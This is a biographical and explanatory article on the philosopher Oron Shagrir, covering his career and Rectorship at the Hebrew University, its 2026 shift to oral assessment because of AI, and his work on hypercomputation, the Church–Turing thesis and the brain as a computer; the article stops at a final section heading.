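# Oron Shagrir: Career and Work in the Philosophy of Computation

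## Education, university posts and present position

Oron Shagrir (born 1961) is an Israeli philosopher of computation and cognitive science. Since October 2025 he has been Rector, the chief academic officer, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, where he also holds the Schulman Chair in Philosophy and is Professor of Philosophy and Cognitive and Brain Sciences. He studies what it takes for a physical thing such as a laptop or a nervous system to compute, and what such a thing can and cannot compute. Oxford University Press published his book *The Nature of Physical Computation* in 2022. He has spent his career at the Hebrew University, apart from his doctorate and some visiting fellowships.

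### Education

Shagrir earned two degrees in Jerusalem, a BSc in mathematics and computer science and then an MA in the history and philosophy of science. His MA supervisor was Itamar Pitowsky, a philosopher of physics who later wrote with him about the limits of computing machines. The National Library of Israel's catalogue record *Shagrir, Oron, 1961-* lists a Hebrew work of his from 1988. Judging by the date, this is probably his MA thesis, although the library does not label it as one.

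Going by its title, the 1988 work compares two approaches to the mind. In the "representational-computational" approach, thinking consists of applying rules to symbols, much as a conventional computer program does. In the "parallel-distributed" approach, many simple units work at the same time, and knowledge is stored in the strengths of the connections between them. Shagrir compared the approaches on two tasks, playing tic-tac-toe and learning the past tense. A rule-based model of English verbs needs a rule ("add -ed") and a list of exceptions such as "went". A network adjusts its connections as it is trained on examples, without having such a rule written into it. David Rumelhart and James McClelland had published a network of this kind in 1986, and researchers were arguing at the time about whether it really worked without rules.

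Shagrir did his doctorate at the University of California, San Diego, then a centre of research on such networks and on computational models of the brain. He received a PhD in philosophy and cognitive science in 1995 under Patricia Churchland, a philosopher who argues that the philosophy of mind has to learn from neuroscience. The National Library of Israel lists a 1994 work by him titled *Computation and its relevance to cognition*, which is very likely his dissertation, since the date and subject both fit. He has continued to work on how computation bears on the study of the mind.

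### Posts at the Hebrew University

Shagrir returned to Jerusalem as a postdoctoral researcher in 1995 and joined the faculty soon after, according to his personal Hebrew University page, *About*. The university's current biography, *Prof. Oron Shagrir*, lists him as head of the Department of Cognitive Science, now called Cognitive and Brain Sciences, from 1997 to 2009. Cognitive science draws on psychology, neuroscience, computer science and philosophy to study the mind. Shagrir was Vice Rector from 2013 to 2017 and Vice President for International Affairs from 2017 to 2025.

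The year he received the Schulman Chair is uncertain, but he held it by 2023, when the International Association for Computing and Philosophy mentioned it in its prize announcement, *2023 Covey Award Winner*.

As vice president he ran the university's International Office for eight years. When the Hebrew University (2025) announced his election as Rector, it credited him with expanding the international degree programmes, building a student exchange network with more than 100 partner institutions and developing collaborations with universities abroad. It also said that he had led the university through the COVID-19 pandemic, the attack of October 7, 2023 and the war that followed. The announcement was congratulatory and gave a figure only for the exchange network, but the period was hard for an office that brings students and researchers to Israel and sends others abroad.

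### Rector

The Senate, the university's governing academic body, elected Shagrir Rector in August 2025. He succeeded Tamir Sheafer, who became President of the university at the start of October. *The Rector*, the Hebrew University's short description of the post, states that the Rector has full authority over the management of academic affairs, including teaching, research, admissions, appointments and academic regulations, and represents the academic authority of the Senate.

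When he was elected, Shagrir told the Hebrew University that he wanted to maintain its leading position in Israel, foster excellent research, expand diversity among students and staff, and introduce innovative technologies for teaching and learning. These aims were general. Sheafer (2025) gave a better idea of what awaited the new leadership in a letter he sent to staff two days before becoming President. He expected the AI revolution to demand flexibility in all the university's work, the state's fiscal crisis to reach the higher education budget, and the international academic boycott to intensify. He also expected support for students on military reserve duty to continue for a long time.

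Much of Shagrir's *Letter from the Rector* (2025), sent on October 19 for the opening of the Hebrew University's academic year, concerned reserve duty and a failing computer system. A ceasefire had just begun, and many reservists were returning to their studies. Shagrir announced that the previous year's academic concessions would continue, with additional support mainly for students who had served more than 300 days. The university had also replaced three older systems for registration and managing studies with a new one, Orbit, which ran slowly and cancelled some students' course registrations. The university had suspended registration for about two weeks. To open the year on time, the administration changed the registration rules and dropped the lotteries for places. Shagrir acknowledged that students found this "exceedingly frustrating" and wrote that there had been no alternative.

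He also wrote that the university encourages diverse opinions, open discourse and protest, but that tense times require greater tolerance and respectful discussion. He promised both Jewish and Arab students a safe and inclusive place to study.

An earlier letter from the same month had already drawn criticism from inside the university. Shagrir, Sheafer and the chief executive, Naama Kaufman-Fass, had written to the community on the release of the hostages from Gaza. They expressed relief, honoured the Israeli dead, thanked the security forces and looked forward to "a future of reconciliation". Matanya Ben-Artzi, an emeritus professor of mathematics, replied that the letter contained no word of shared grief for the people of Gaza, although the administration had issued it in Arabic too. He objected to its proud mention of some 8,000 students who had enlisted, in a war that he regards as genocide.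 He would also have expected an offer to help rebuild Gaza's ruined universities. BRICUP's *Hebrew University illustrates why boycotting Israeli universities should continue* (2025) brought the exchange to a wider public. BRICUP, a British group that campaigns for the academic boycott, had an obvious interest in publishing it.

War interrupted the academic year again on February 28, 2026, when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. The Israeli Home Front Command, which directs civil defence, in effect banned gatherings and closed nonessential workplaces. The next day, a letter from the university's American supporters' organisation, AFHU (2026), described the university as in emergency mode. *Update letter to the university community*, an undated letter by Sheafer, Shagrir and Kaufman-Fass that is probably from these weeks, mentions daily meetings on the government's directives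 and their effect on teaching and research.

Teaching in person resumed on April 12. Three days earlier, Sheafer and Shagrir (2026) set out the terms of the return in *Update Regarding Instruction And Exams For The Remainder Of The Semester*, which shows the kind of detail that the office deals with. Attendance was optional in the first week, except in courses that students cannot take remotely, such as laboratory and clinical courses. Examinations left over from the first semester began on April 15, in the middle of second-semester classes, and students could miss up to five days of class before each one. Students entitled to a second examination date could look at the paper and leave after 30 to 60 minutes without handing anything in, and the sitting would not count as an attempt. They then had to take a special session later and could not keep the grade from the first examination.

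In May the two men wrote to students about a fellow student whom a court had sentenced to prison for serious sexual offences against a former partner. He remained free to attend classes while he appealed. In *The University's Response to a Severe Case of Sexual Harassment* (Sheafer and Shagrir, 2026), they condemned the offences but explained that the regulations did not allow them to bar him from campus, because he had committed the offences elsewhere and outside any university activity. They referred anyone who felt threatened to the university's office for the prevention of sexual harassment and wrote that the university was examining its existing norms.

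### The 2026 decision on examinations

By the autumn of 2026, AI had become a practical problem for anyone who had to grade students. In Idan Eretz's October 17 report for the business newspaper Globes, *הגשות בכתב יד ושחזור העבודה בעל פה* (2026), senior lecturers admitted that Israeli universities had no uniform plan and that each lecturer was coping alone. Less than three weeks later, the Russian-language Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il reported that the Hebrew University had adopted a general policy (*Еврейский университет меняет систему экзаменации студентов из-за ИИ*, 2026).

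The university accepted the recommendations of an internal committee of senior teaching administrators, chaired by the vice-rector for academic affairs. The committee found that homework and take-home examinations no longer reliably assess what students know, because AI can do them. It concluded the same about all unsupervised assessment, including reading assignments, and equated handing in work written entirely by AI with copying.

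Many lecturers had already reacted by going back to traditional examinations. The committee noted that these do not teach students to do research or write academic texts. It therefore recommended adding oral examinations, which the university had seldom used, and requiring every student to defend each seminar paper orally. Students would still practise writing long papers, and lecturers could find out whether they understood what they had written. Other proposals were classroom tests and exercises, grades for participation, and class presentations followed by questions. Every lecturer and department must now review how they assess students. Lecturers will need training in the new methods, and each academic unit is to check whether its curriculum is still up to date.

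NEWSru.co.il also cited a January 2026 survey by the National Union of Students, in which 87% of students said they often use AI and 38% said they use it to prepare exercises and written work. The survey also found that 43% believe students are using AI in breach of the rules, though this does not measure how much cheating occurs. These results would give a committee reason to stop relying on work done at home.

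The rector appointed the committee, but NEWSru.co.il does not name the rector or date the appointment. Shagrir is the more likely of the two, since he had been in office for thirteen months when the news appeared, but Sheafer could have appointed the committee before he left the post. Shagrir is now responsible for carrying out the policy because teaching and academic regulations fall under the Rector.

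### Fellowships, editorial work and prizes

Outside Jerusalem, Shagrir has been a visiting fellow at the University of Pittsburgh's Center for Philosophy of Science and an Erskine Fellow at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. Jack Copeland, a philosopher and historian of computing at Canterbury, has been his most regular co-author on the limits of machines. Shagrir, Copeland and the philosopher Carl Posy edited *Computability: Turing, Gödel, Church, and Beyond* (MIT Press, 2013). Shagrir and Copeland's book *The Indeterminacy of Computation* is forthcoming from Cambridge University Press.

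He was an associate editor of the journal *Cognitive Science* and has sat on the editorial boards of several journals and book series. These include *The Rutherford Journal*, which covers the history and philosophy of science and technology, and Springer's Studies in Brain and Mind series.

Shagrir received the Covey Award in 2023 and the American Philosophical Association's K. Jon Barwise Prize in 2024. The International Association for Computing and Philosophy (IACAP) gives the Covey Award to senior scholars with a substantial record of innovative research in computing and philosophy. Its board singled out his contribution to theories of computation, and he gave the award's keynote address at the IACAP conference in Prague in July 2023. The Barwise Prize is for sustained contributions to philosophy and computing.

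### The ideas his training joined

Shagrir's first degree was in the field that studies computation mathematically, and his doctorate was in a field that studies brains as computing systems. His work relies on some basic terms from both.

A Turing machine is Alan Turing's 1936 mathematical model of step-by-step calculation by fixed rules. It works on a tape, which is a row of squares as long as the calculation requires, and each square is blank or holds one symbol. The machine reads one square at a time and is always in one of a finite number of states. For each combination of state and symbol, its rules determine what to write in the square, whether to move left or right, and which state to enter next.

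For example, suppose the tape holds 1011, which is eleven in binary, and the machine starts at the right-hand end. If it reads a 1, it writes a 0, moves one square to the left and stays in the same state. If it reads a 0 or a blank, it writes a 1 and stops. The two 1s on the right become 0s, the 0 beside them becomes a 1, and the tape then holds 1100, which is twelve. The machine can add one to any binary number with these rules.

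More elaborate tables of rules can handle far harder tasks. The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can calculate whatever anyone can calculate by a step-by-step routine. It is also named after the American logician Alonzo Church, who reached an equivalent claim in the same year by a different method. It is a thesis rather than a theorem because "step-by-step routine" is an informal notion. The main evidence for it is that very different attempts to make the notion exact, including Church's and Turing's, cover the same calculations. No Turing machine can determine, for every Turing machine and every starting tape, whether that machine will eventually stop, so if the thesis is true, no step-by-step routine can either.

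A person could follow these routines with pencil and paper. Physical computation is what a concrete system such as a laptop or a nervous system does when it computes, as opposed to a mathematical model. A Turing machine never breaks down or runs out of tape, whereas a laptop has limited memory and needs electricity. Another problem is which physical systems compute at all. People readily say that laptops, smartphones and nervous systems compute, but, as the Hebrew University puts Shagrir's question, they seldom think to say so of stomachs, hurricanes, rocks or chairs. Orderly change cannot be the whole answer, because a stomach also takes in food and processes it in orderly stages.

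Shagrir's answer is that computation always involves representations, and that this sets the laptop and the nervous system apart from the stomach. A representation is a state of a system that stands for something, called its content. The marks 1011 on the tape represent eleven to someone reading binary notation and one thousand and eleven to someone reading ordinary decimals. On the decimal reading, the machine described above has turned 1,011 into 1,100, so it has not added one, although the marks and movements are the same.

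## Work with Pitowsky and Copeland on the limits of machines

The Church–Turing thesis sets a limit on what a person can calculate by following rules with pencil and paper. From 2002 on, Shagrir published papers on whether the same limit holds for every physically possible machine. He wrote most of them with Pitowsky, his former MA supervisor, or with Copeland.

People often treat the two questions as one. Turing did not prove that his universal machine can compute every function that a computer of any design can compute, but the philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote that Turing had, in a passage Shagrir (2022) quotes in *The Nature of Physical Computation*.

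### Three separate claims

In 1936 a "computer" was a clerk who calculated by rote. Shagrir wrote in *Effective Computation by Humans and Machines* (2002) that, on the dominant reading, Turing and Church wanted to characterise what such a person can compute. Turing's main argument for the Church-Turing thesis assumes human limits. The clerk can take in only so many symbols at a glance, changes one symbol at a time and has a finite number of states of mind. A Turing machine can copy every step such a clerk takes, so it can compute whatever the clerk can.

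A machine need not have these limits. Robin Gandy, a student of Turing's, pointed out in 1980 that a machine might print any number of symbols at once. He therefore argued separately for what is now called Gandy's thesis, that a Turing machine can calculate whatever a discrete deterministic mechanical device can calculate. A discrete device changes in separate steps, as a digital computer does.

Copeland and Shagrir, in *Physical Computation* (2007), set out Gandy's argument in two steps. Gandy first laid down four principles for such devices. Simplified, they are:

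- A fixed rule gives each state of the device from the state before it.
- There is a limit on how complex the structure of a state can be.
- The device consists of a limited number of types of basic parts.
- Each part changes only in response to a limited neighbourhood.

The last principle rests on the physical assumptions that parts have a minimum size and that no influence travels faster than light. Gandy then proved that a Turing machine can compute anything that a device obeying all four principles can. One such device is John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that all update at once. Each cell's next state depends only on its current state and those of its eight neighbours.

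The broader physical thesis is that no physical computing system computes a function that a Turing machine cannot. (A function pairs each input with one output.) The thesis also covers machines that Gandy set aside, such as analogue devices with continuously varying quantities and machines with a random element. If it is false, hypercomputation (computing a function that no Turing machine can) is physically possible.

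### The halting problem

The standard example of a function that no Turing machine can compute is the halting function. It takes two numbers, *m* and *n*, where *m* identifies a machine in a numbered list of all Turing machines and *n* is that machine's input. Its value is 1 if machine *m* eventually stops on input *n*, and 0 if it runs forever. The halting problem is the problem of computing this function.

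No Turing machine can determine, for every machine and input, whether the machine eventually stops on that input. Suppose a machine H could. One could then build a machine D that takes any number *m* and uses H to find out whether machine *m* stops on input *m*. D runs forever if machine *m* stops, and stops if machine *m* runs forever. Like every Turing machine, D has a number. Given that number as input, D stops if and only if it does not stop, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

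A universal Turing machine, which can imitate any other Turing machine, can handle half of the halting problem by running machine *m* on input *n* and reporting if *m* stops. But as long as *m* is still running, even after a million steps, it could stop at the next step or never stop.

### The relativistic device

*Physical hypercomputation and the Church-Turing thesis* (Shagrir and Pitowsky 2003) describes a device that would compute a function no Turing machine can compute and that is compatible with general relativity. Pitowsky had presented the basic idea in a 1986 lecture and published it in 1990. David Malament and Mark Hogarth later found spacetimes suited to such a device.

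In relativity, clocks that follow different paths can record different amounts of time. Some solutions of Einstein's equations contain a path on which a clock would tick forever, even though the entire path lies in the past of a single point on another path. A traveller on the other path reaches that point after a finite time, say an hour, and by then can have received a signal from anywhere on the endless path.

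The device consists of two ordinary Turing machines, here called the simulator and the observer. The simulator takes the endless path and the observer takes the other one. They work as follows:

1. The observer receives *m* and *n* and writes 0 in its output square.
2. It sends both numbers to the simulator.
3. The simulator imitates machine *m* on input *n*, step by step. If the imitated machine stops, the simulator immediately sends the observer a signal. Otherwise it sends nothing.
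4. The observer waits an hour by its own clock. If a signal arrives, it replaces the 0 with a 1.

If the imitated machine stops at any step, even its trillionth, the simulator reaches that step somewhere along its path, and the signal arrives within the observer's hour. So if no signal arrives within the hour, the imitated machine never stops, and the 0 in the output square is correct. With two computers on the same desk, an hour without a signal would mean only that the machine had not stopped yet.

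In *The Church-Turing Thesis*, Copeland and Shagrir (2019) considered the version by István Németi and his colleagues in Budapest the most physically realistic. The simulator stays on Earth while the observer flies into a slowly rotating black hole. As the observer approaches the outer horizon, clocks on Earth run faster and faster relative to its own, without limit. Németi argues that on a carefully chosen course, the forces from the rotation would counterbalance the gravity that would otherwise tear the observer apart. The observer could then use the answer in further calculations.

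### What the device refutes

Shagrir and Pitowsky concluded that the device does not refute the Church–Turing thesis but may be a counterexample to Gandy's. The Church–Turing thesis concerns step-by-step routines that a person could complete, and nobody can complete infinitely many steps. Gandy's thesis is more vulnerable because the device is made of two digital machines, contains nothing random, and needs neither infinitely small parts nor signals faster than light.

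Gandy proved his theorem, so a device that computes the halting function must break one of his principles. Copeland and Shagrir traced the conflict to two meanings of "deterministic". Gandy took the word to mean that a device's initial state fixes all its later behaviour, and the relativistic device meets that condition. But his first principle also requires each state to follow from the one immediately before it. When the imitated machine never stops, the observer's final state has no immediate predecessor, because infinitely many further steps follow each step of the simulator. The final state is the limit of all the silent states before it.

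Copeland and Shagrir still call the device deterministic, as physicists would, because its laws involve no chance. On their view, Gandy's theorem is correct but covers fewer machines than he supposed. The 2003 paper gave the observer a "decision moment" at which it settles on its answer. Shagrir later noted that this only moves the gap, because the decision moment has no immediate predecessor either.

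Gandy kept his principles strict because, he argued, weakening almost any of them makes every function calculable, which he seems to have thought absurd. Copeland and Shagrir replied that a function is computable only relative to certain resources. Calling the halting function uncomputable means that a Turing machine's resources are not enough to compute it. This answers the charge of absurdity but does not show that greater resources exist in nature. Nayebi (2012) defended Gandy's thesis against opposing arguments and rejected physical hypercomputation in general.

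### Objections to the device

Some critics deny that the device computes at all. Gualtiero Piccinini, a philosopher of computation, argues in *Deflating Hypercomputation* that a computer must be something an observer such as a human being can use to obtain the values of a function. He thinks no recent proposal for a hypercomputer passes this test. The relativistic device can run only once, because the simulator no longer exists when the observer has its answer. But this seems a poor reason to deny that it computes, since a laptop that burned out after one calculation would still have done the calculation. Piccinini could more plausibly object that nobody can get such a device to work even once.

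Copeland and Shagrir answered that it is appropriate to say the device computes because it is just two communicating Turing machines. Shagrir added that it computes according to most philosophical accounts of computation, including Piccinini's own.

The physical objections are harder to meet. John Earman and John Norton argued in 1993 that the plausibility of such devices depends on unsolved problems in general relativity, including whether nature allows observers to receive signals from regions where the theory breaks down. They also pointed out that a light signal could destroy the observer, because fitting an endless history into an hour compresses the signal's waves and raises their energy.

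Memory is another difficulty. An ordinary Turing machine needs only a finite amount of tape at any moment, although there is no limit on how much it may eventually need. The simulator completes an infinite run, so it may need an infinite tape, as well as unlimited matter and energy. Németi's group has proposed solutions to the signal and energy problems, and the 2003 paper discussed memory.

In 2022 Shagrir judged that these problems "cast heavy doubt" on the device and that it was unclear whether the physical thesis is true. He still concluded that if it makes sense to describe the device as a physical system that computes, then following a step-by-step algorithm is not part of what physical computation means.

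### Accelerating machines

Copeland had approached the halting problem differently, through accelerating Turing machines. Such a machine takes one second for its first step, half a second for its second, a quarter for its third, and so on. After *n* steps it has used 2 − 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ seconds, so it finishes infinitely many steps within two seconds. Copeland (2002) traced this pattern to Bertrand Russell, Ralph Blake and Hermann Weyl.

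To solve the halting problem, the accelerating machine writes 0 in a chosen square and simulates machine *m* on input *n* at ever greater speed. If *m* halts, the accelerating machine replaces the 0 with a 1. After two seconds, the square should hold the right answer. Copeland concluded in *Even Turing Machines Can Compute Uncomputable Functions* (1998) that a Turing machine can compute the halting function if it accelerates. This seems to contradict Turing's proof that no Turing machine computes that function.

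In *Super-Tasks, Accelerating Turing Machines and Uncomputability* (2004), Shagrir approached the puzzle through an older one. In 1954 James Thomson imagined a lamp that someone switches on and off infinitely often in two minutes, and wondered whether it would be on or off at the end. Thomson argued that it could not be on, because each time it is switched on it is then switched off, and that it could not be off for the corresponding reason. He concluded that such tasks make no sense. Paul Benacerraf replied that the instructions cover every moment before the two minutes are up but not the end itself, so the lamp could then be on or off without contradicting them.

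Shagrir applied Benacerraf's reply to Copeland's machine. If the imitated machine never stops, the program determines what is on the tape at every moment before two seconds, but not at two seconds. People expect to find a 0 in the square because they assume that ink stays where it is, but this is an assumption about a physical object and isn't part of a Turing machine's rules. Shagrir argued that if anything computes the halting function, it is the physical device, and that the Turing machine computes exactly what it would at normal speed.

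One can add a rule for the final moment, for example that each square then shows the value it has settled on. Joel Hamkins and Andy Lewis defined a machine of this kind, and it can compute the halting function. But it is no longer the machine that Turing defined, and its extra power comes from the added rule, since speed only produces results sooner.

Copeland had instead distinguished two senses of computing. In the internal sense, a machine has to reach its result within its own computation. In the external sense, it is enough that someone can read the right value from a particular place at a particular time. He and Shagrir combined their approaches in 2011 in *Do accelerating Turing machines compute the uncomputable?* They separated accelerating machines whose definition includes the final moment from those whose definition leaves it out, and argued that the former are not Turing machines.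 They concluded that no accelerating Turing machine computes the halting function internally, but that one can do so externally if a Turing machine is thought of as a thing that exists in time, with a tape to inspect after two seconds, and not as a purely mathematical object.

Accelerating machines are less physically plausible than the relativistic device. Their parts would eventually have to move faster than light, whereas both machines in the relativistic device run at normal speed by their own clocks. Brian Davies avoided unlimited speeds with a series of machines in which each builds a smaller and faster successor, but his series requires infinitely divisible matter. Copeland's machine and Davies's series each violate one of the two physical assumptions behind Gandy's fourth principle.

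### Gödel, Turing and the 2013 volume

The historical work also examined Turing's reliance on human limits. Kurt Gödel accepted Turing's definition of a mechanical procedure, but in a 1972 note he accused Turing of the philosophical error of thinking his argument showed that the mind cannot go beyond mechanical procedures. Gödel objected that the mind is always developing. Copeland and Shagrir defended Turing in "Turing versus Gödel on Computability and the Mind", a chapter of their edited volume *Computability* (2013). In their view, the 1936 argument concerned a person calculating by rote and implied no such limit on the mind. Turing later suggested that learning can turn a mind from one machine into another.

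In the same volume, Saul Kripke proposed a way to derive the Church–Turing thesis from Gödel's own work. He treated computation as a kind of mathematical deduction. Turing had shown that his universal machine can prove every provable formula of first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some". So if every deduction can be written as a proof in that logic, a Turing machine can carry out every computation. Copeland and Shagrir replied that this assumption about deductions rests on intuition, so Kripke had derived one unprovable thesis from another. They agreed with Turing that every argument for his thesis is in the end an appeal to intuition, but they still considered the thesis well established.

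### The universe as a computer

*The Turing Guide* (2017), a collection on Turing's life and work, includes a chapter by Copeland, Mark Sprevak and Shagrir on whether the whole universe is a computer. They distinguished two versions of the idea and concluded that nobody yet knows whether either is true.

In their 2019 article for computer scientists in *Communications of the ACM*, Copeland and Shagrir explained more fully why such questions are open. They argued that the name "Church–Turing thesis" is now used for several claims that neither Church nor Turing made. One is that every algorithm can be written as a program that a Turing machine could run. Another is that a Turing machine that can make random choices can efficiently imitate any reasonable computer. Quantum computers may refute this second claim, since Peter Shor's quantum algorithm finds the prime factors of a number much faster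 than any known conventional method.

They then divided the physical claims into three, taking the first two from Piccinini:

- **Modest:** a Turing machine can compute every function that a physical computing system computes.
- **Bold:** a Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system, computing or not, as accurately as one likes.
- **Super-bold:** a Turing machine can calculate every aspect of a physical system's behaviour, including the answers to questions about its unlimited future.

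A Turing machine shows why the last two differ. Another Turing machine can reproduce each of its steps, but no Turing machine can determine in every case whether it will ever stop. In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved a similar result in physics. They showed that no algorithm can always determine, from the interactions between a material's particles, whether there is a gap between its lowest energy level and the next. Their proof encodes the halting problem in the material, though they admitted that their model was highly artificial.

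Copeland and Shagrir found "not a shred of evidence" that even the super-bold claim is false in the actual universe, but thought it premature to call it true. They also left the modest claim open, with the relativistic device as one of the most serious challenges to it. A year later, in *Physical Computability Theses* (2020), they credited Pitowsky with helping to formulate all three claims.

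## The brain as a computer and the work with Bechtel

Neuroscientists simulate the brain on computers and also say that the brain itself computes, whereas astronomers who simulate the solar system don't suppose that the planets compute their orbits. In *Why we view the brain as a computer*, Shagrir (2006) asked what justifies this difference. He wrote the paper while he was head of cognitive science in Jerusalem, and much of his later work on the brain develops the answer he gave in it.

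### Why brains and not stomachs

Equations cannot justify the difference, because they also describe stomachs, planets and washing machines. Shagrir examined the other conditions philosophers had proposed and found that none separated clear computers from clear non-computers. One was that a computer's states must represent something regardless of how anyone interprets them. This would count stomachs as computers, because their contents carry information about recent meals whether or not anyone looks, and exclude chess programs, because their symbols stand for pieces only because people have decided they do. Another was that a computer must follow an algorithm in separate steps. This would exclude analogue computers and many neural networks, and on a looser reading of "algorithm" every physical process would qualify.

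Shagrir concluded that anything can count as a computer and that being one is partly a matter of perspective. The philosopher John Searle had gone further, arguing that a science of the brain's computations could never be a natural science because observers assign computation to things. Shagrir thought this did not follow, because scientists who decide to describe the brain as a computer still have to discover what its states represent and what operations it performs on them.

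To find out why scientists make this decision about brains, he examined a book by Reza Shadmehr and Steven Wise on how the brain directs the hand to a target. To reach for a cup, the brain must locate the cup relative to the body. The position of the cup's image on the retina changes whenever the eye turns, so the brain has to combine that position with the direction of the eye. In the simplest case, if the eye points 20 degrees to the right and the cup appears 5 degrees to the left of the centre of gaze, the cup is 15 degrees to the right of the head's midline. Richard Andersen and his colleagues had recorded from cells in one area of the monkey's parietal cortex and found that 57% combined the two kinds of information, while 15% responded only to eye position and 21% only to position on the retina. David Zipser and Andersen later trained an artificial network on the task, and its intermediate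 units came to behave much like the cells that combine the information.

Shagrir calls this a semantic task, meaning one that scientists specify by what the inputs and outputs represent, which they do not do for digestion. He argued that even a full account of the electrical and chemical events would not explain why the last cells in the chain carry information about the target's location and not, for example, its colour. In his view, they do so because a mathematical relation between the cells' states matches a relation between the things those states represent.

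His simplest illustration is an imaginary cell that detects brown cows. One input is strong when something brown is in view, and the other is strong when a cow is. The cell responds strongly only when both inputs are strong, so it acts as an AND gate. In the world, brown cows are the overlap between the set of brown things and the set of cows. The cell's AND operation matches this overlap, which is why a strong response stands for a brown cow.

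This answer does not fully settle whether the stomach is a computer. Shagrir allowed that stomachs carry information about meals, so someone could treat digestion as a semantic task. He did not call the stomach a computer because nobody is trying to explain such a task, which makes the distinction depend partly on what scientists want to know. Mazviita Chirimuuta, in *Your Brain Is Like a Computer*, also gives scientists' interests an important role but holds only that the brain is like a computer in some respects. She argues that the comparison helps scientists separate what serves information processing from what merely keeps the cells alive, and ignore most of the brain's complexity. If she is right, the success of computational models shows that the comparison is useful but leaves open whether brains literally compute.

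### Holding the eyes in position

In later papers Shagrir used a real system in which the match is easier to see. To hold the eyes to one side, the muscles must keep pulling, so the brain must keep signalling the eyes' position after the movement ends. The incoming commands encode velocity, which a brainstem network called the neural integrator converts into position. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr’s Three Levels of Analysis*, explain that in cats, monkeys and goldfish the network for horizontal movements appears to lie in two small clusters of cells. It receives velocity signals for movements that compensate for a turn of the head, jump to a new target or follow a moving one.

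Integration adds up a changing quantity over time. If *x* is the eye's position and *v* its velocity, then

x(t) = x(0) + ∫₀ᵗ v(s) ds

Suppose the eye starts straight ahead and turns right at 10 degrees a second for half a second. Its position shifts by 10 × 0.5 = 5 degrees. The velocity then falls to zero, so its integral stops growing and the eye stays at 5 degrees. Meanwhile, the network receives a half-second signal that encodes 10 degrees a second. Its output changes to a level that encodes 5 degrees and stays there after the signal ends.

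Integration therefore occurs both in the brainstem, where it relates one neural signal to another, and in the eye socket, where it relates the eye's velocity to its position. These two relations match, but the signals themselves need not resemble the eye or its movement. If the network factorised numbers instead, its output would not encode the right position and the eye would end up in the wrong place.

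The eyeball's position is the integral of its velocity, so it satisfies the equation, yet nobody says that the eyeball computes. The same is true of a rain barrel, which gains 5 litres if water runs in at 10 litres a minute for half a minute. On Shagrir's account, neither is computing, because the eye's position and the water level do not represent anything else. But if a sailor made the flow proportional to a boat's speed and read the distance travelled from the water level, the level would represent distance and the barrel would compute it. Shagrir accepted this kind of consequence in his 2022 book, where he allowed that every physical system could perform some computation under certain circumstances.

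He named the idea in *Brains as analog-model computers* (2010), where "analog-model" does not mean that the brain's quantities are continuous. In *The Brain as an Input–Output Model of the World* (2018), he put it more generally, writing that computational approaches assume that what the nervous system does with its inputs mirrors relations in the world. One difficulty is that the match is never exact. Bechtel and Shagrir acknowledge that it involves a great deal of approximation and idealisation, but they do not specify how close it has to be, and a looser standard makes it easier to find a match somewhere.

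### Marr's three levels

Shagrir found support for his view in the work of David Marr, a British neuroscientist whose book *Vision* appeared in 1982, after his death. Marr held that a full explanation of an information-processing system has three levels:

- **Computational:** what the system computes, and why.
- **Algorithmic:** how the system represents its inputs and outputs, and by what procedure it gets from one to the other.
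- **Implementational:** what physical parts carry out the procedure.

For an adding machine, the computational level specifies that it adds. The algorithmic level covers whether it uses binary or Roman numerals and how it carries digits, and the implementational level covers its cogs or transistors. All three concern the same machine, so they differ from levels of size such as molecules and cells. Marr (1976) had earlier listed four levels in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, with an extra one for fitting an algorithm to particular mechanisms.

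Philosophers have disagreed most about the computational level. Many thought it only states the task that the other two levels explain. Frances Egan thought it was a purely mathematical theory, and that describing what the states represent adds only a helpful gloss. In *Marr on Computational-Level Theories* (2010), Shagrir argued that such readings neglect Marr's "why", the requirement that the computational level also explain why the function suits the task. On his reading, it does this by showing that relations between the cells resemble relations between the things they represent. Bechtel and Shagrir concede that Marr never discussed such resemblance explicitly, so this reading is a reconstruction from his theories of particular visual tasks.

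One of these theories concerns depth perception. The two eyes receive slightly different images, and the brain can use the differences to judge distance, but it first has to work out which spot in the left image matches which spot in the right. With four identical dots in each image, there are 16 possible pairs, and only four are correct. Marr and Tomaso Poggio proposed that the visual system looks for a pairing in which each dot has at most one partner and the difference in position between partners varies smoothly almost everywhere.

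The two conditions specify what the system computes. In *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, Shagrir and Bechtel (2017) explain that this computation works because a point on a surface is in only one place at a time and most objects have fairly smooth surfaces. In a world full of spiky objects, there would be no reason to expect the same calculation to find the right pairs, even if the cells were exactly as they are now. The explanation therefore has to include facts about the world outside the cells.

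Shagrir and Bechtel thought Marr had relied too much on general knowledge of the world, when finding out what an animal needs to compute can take experiments. They cited research showing that a diving gannet can tell how soon it will hit the water by using a quantity easily calculated from how fast an image expands. They admitted that their approach was harder to apply to memory, because remembering an event is difficult to describe as a mathematical function.

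### What each level adds

William Bechtel is a philosopher of science at the University of California, San Diego, where Shagrir took his doctorate. He is a leading advocate of mechanistic explanation, which explains what a system does by identifying its parts, what each part does and how they work together. In their 2015 paper, published in a journal issue about whether science needs all of Marr's levels, Bechtel and Shagrir argued that it does, because each level explains something the others do not.

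Shagrir and Bechtel used the eye system as their example for the computational level. A complete wiring diagram of the brainstem would show how the network integrates, but not why integration is the right operation for moving the eyes. That depends on how the eye's velocity relates to its position. Once recordings showed that the network turned velocity signals into position signals, this relation also helped theorists quickly infer that it must be integrating.

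For the algorithmic level they turned to patterns of connection that have the same effect in many different materials. In one such pattern, X and Y inhibit each other. While Y is active, it takes a strong input to switch X on. Once on, X suppresses Y and can stay on even when the input weakens. John Tyson and his colleagues showed with computer models that, under a wide range of conditions, this switch turns on at a high input and off only at a much lower one. One can understand the switch without knowing what X and Y are. Another pattern, common in the brain, links a central region in both directions with two others. Models suggest that it helps distant regions synchronise their activity without a delay.

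Few people dispute the need for the implementational level, so Bechtel and Shagrir spent little time on it. Not every material can carry out every algorithm, and many features of a system's behaviour come from its physical details. The levels also limit one another, so knowing the task and what neurons can do narrows down the possible algorithms.

The paper argues convincingly for three kinds of question, but is weaker on how the answers fit together because it does not analyse any one system at all three levels. The switch example comes from gene control in cells, which, as Bechtel and Shagrir recognise, may not look like information processing at all.

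### The objection that computations are only sketches

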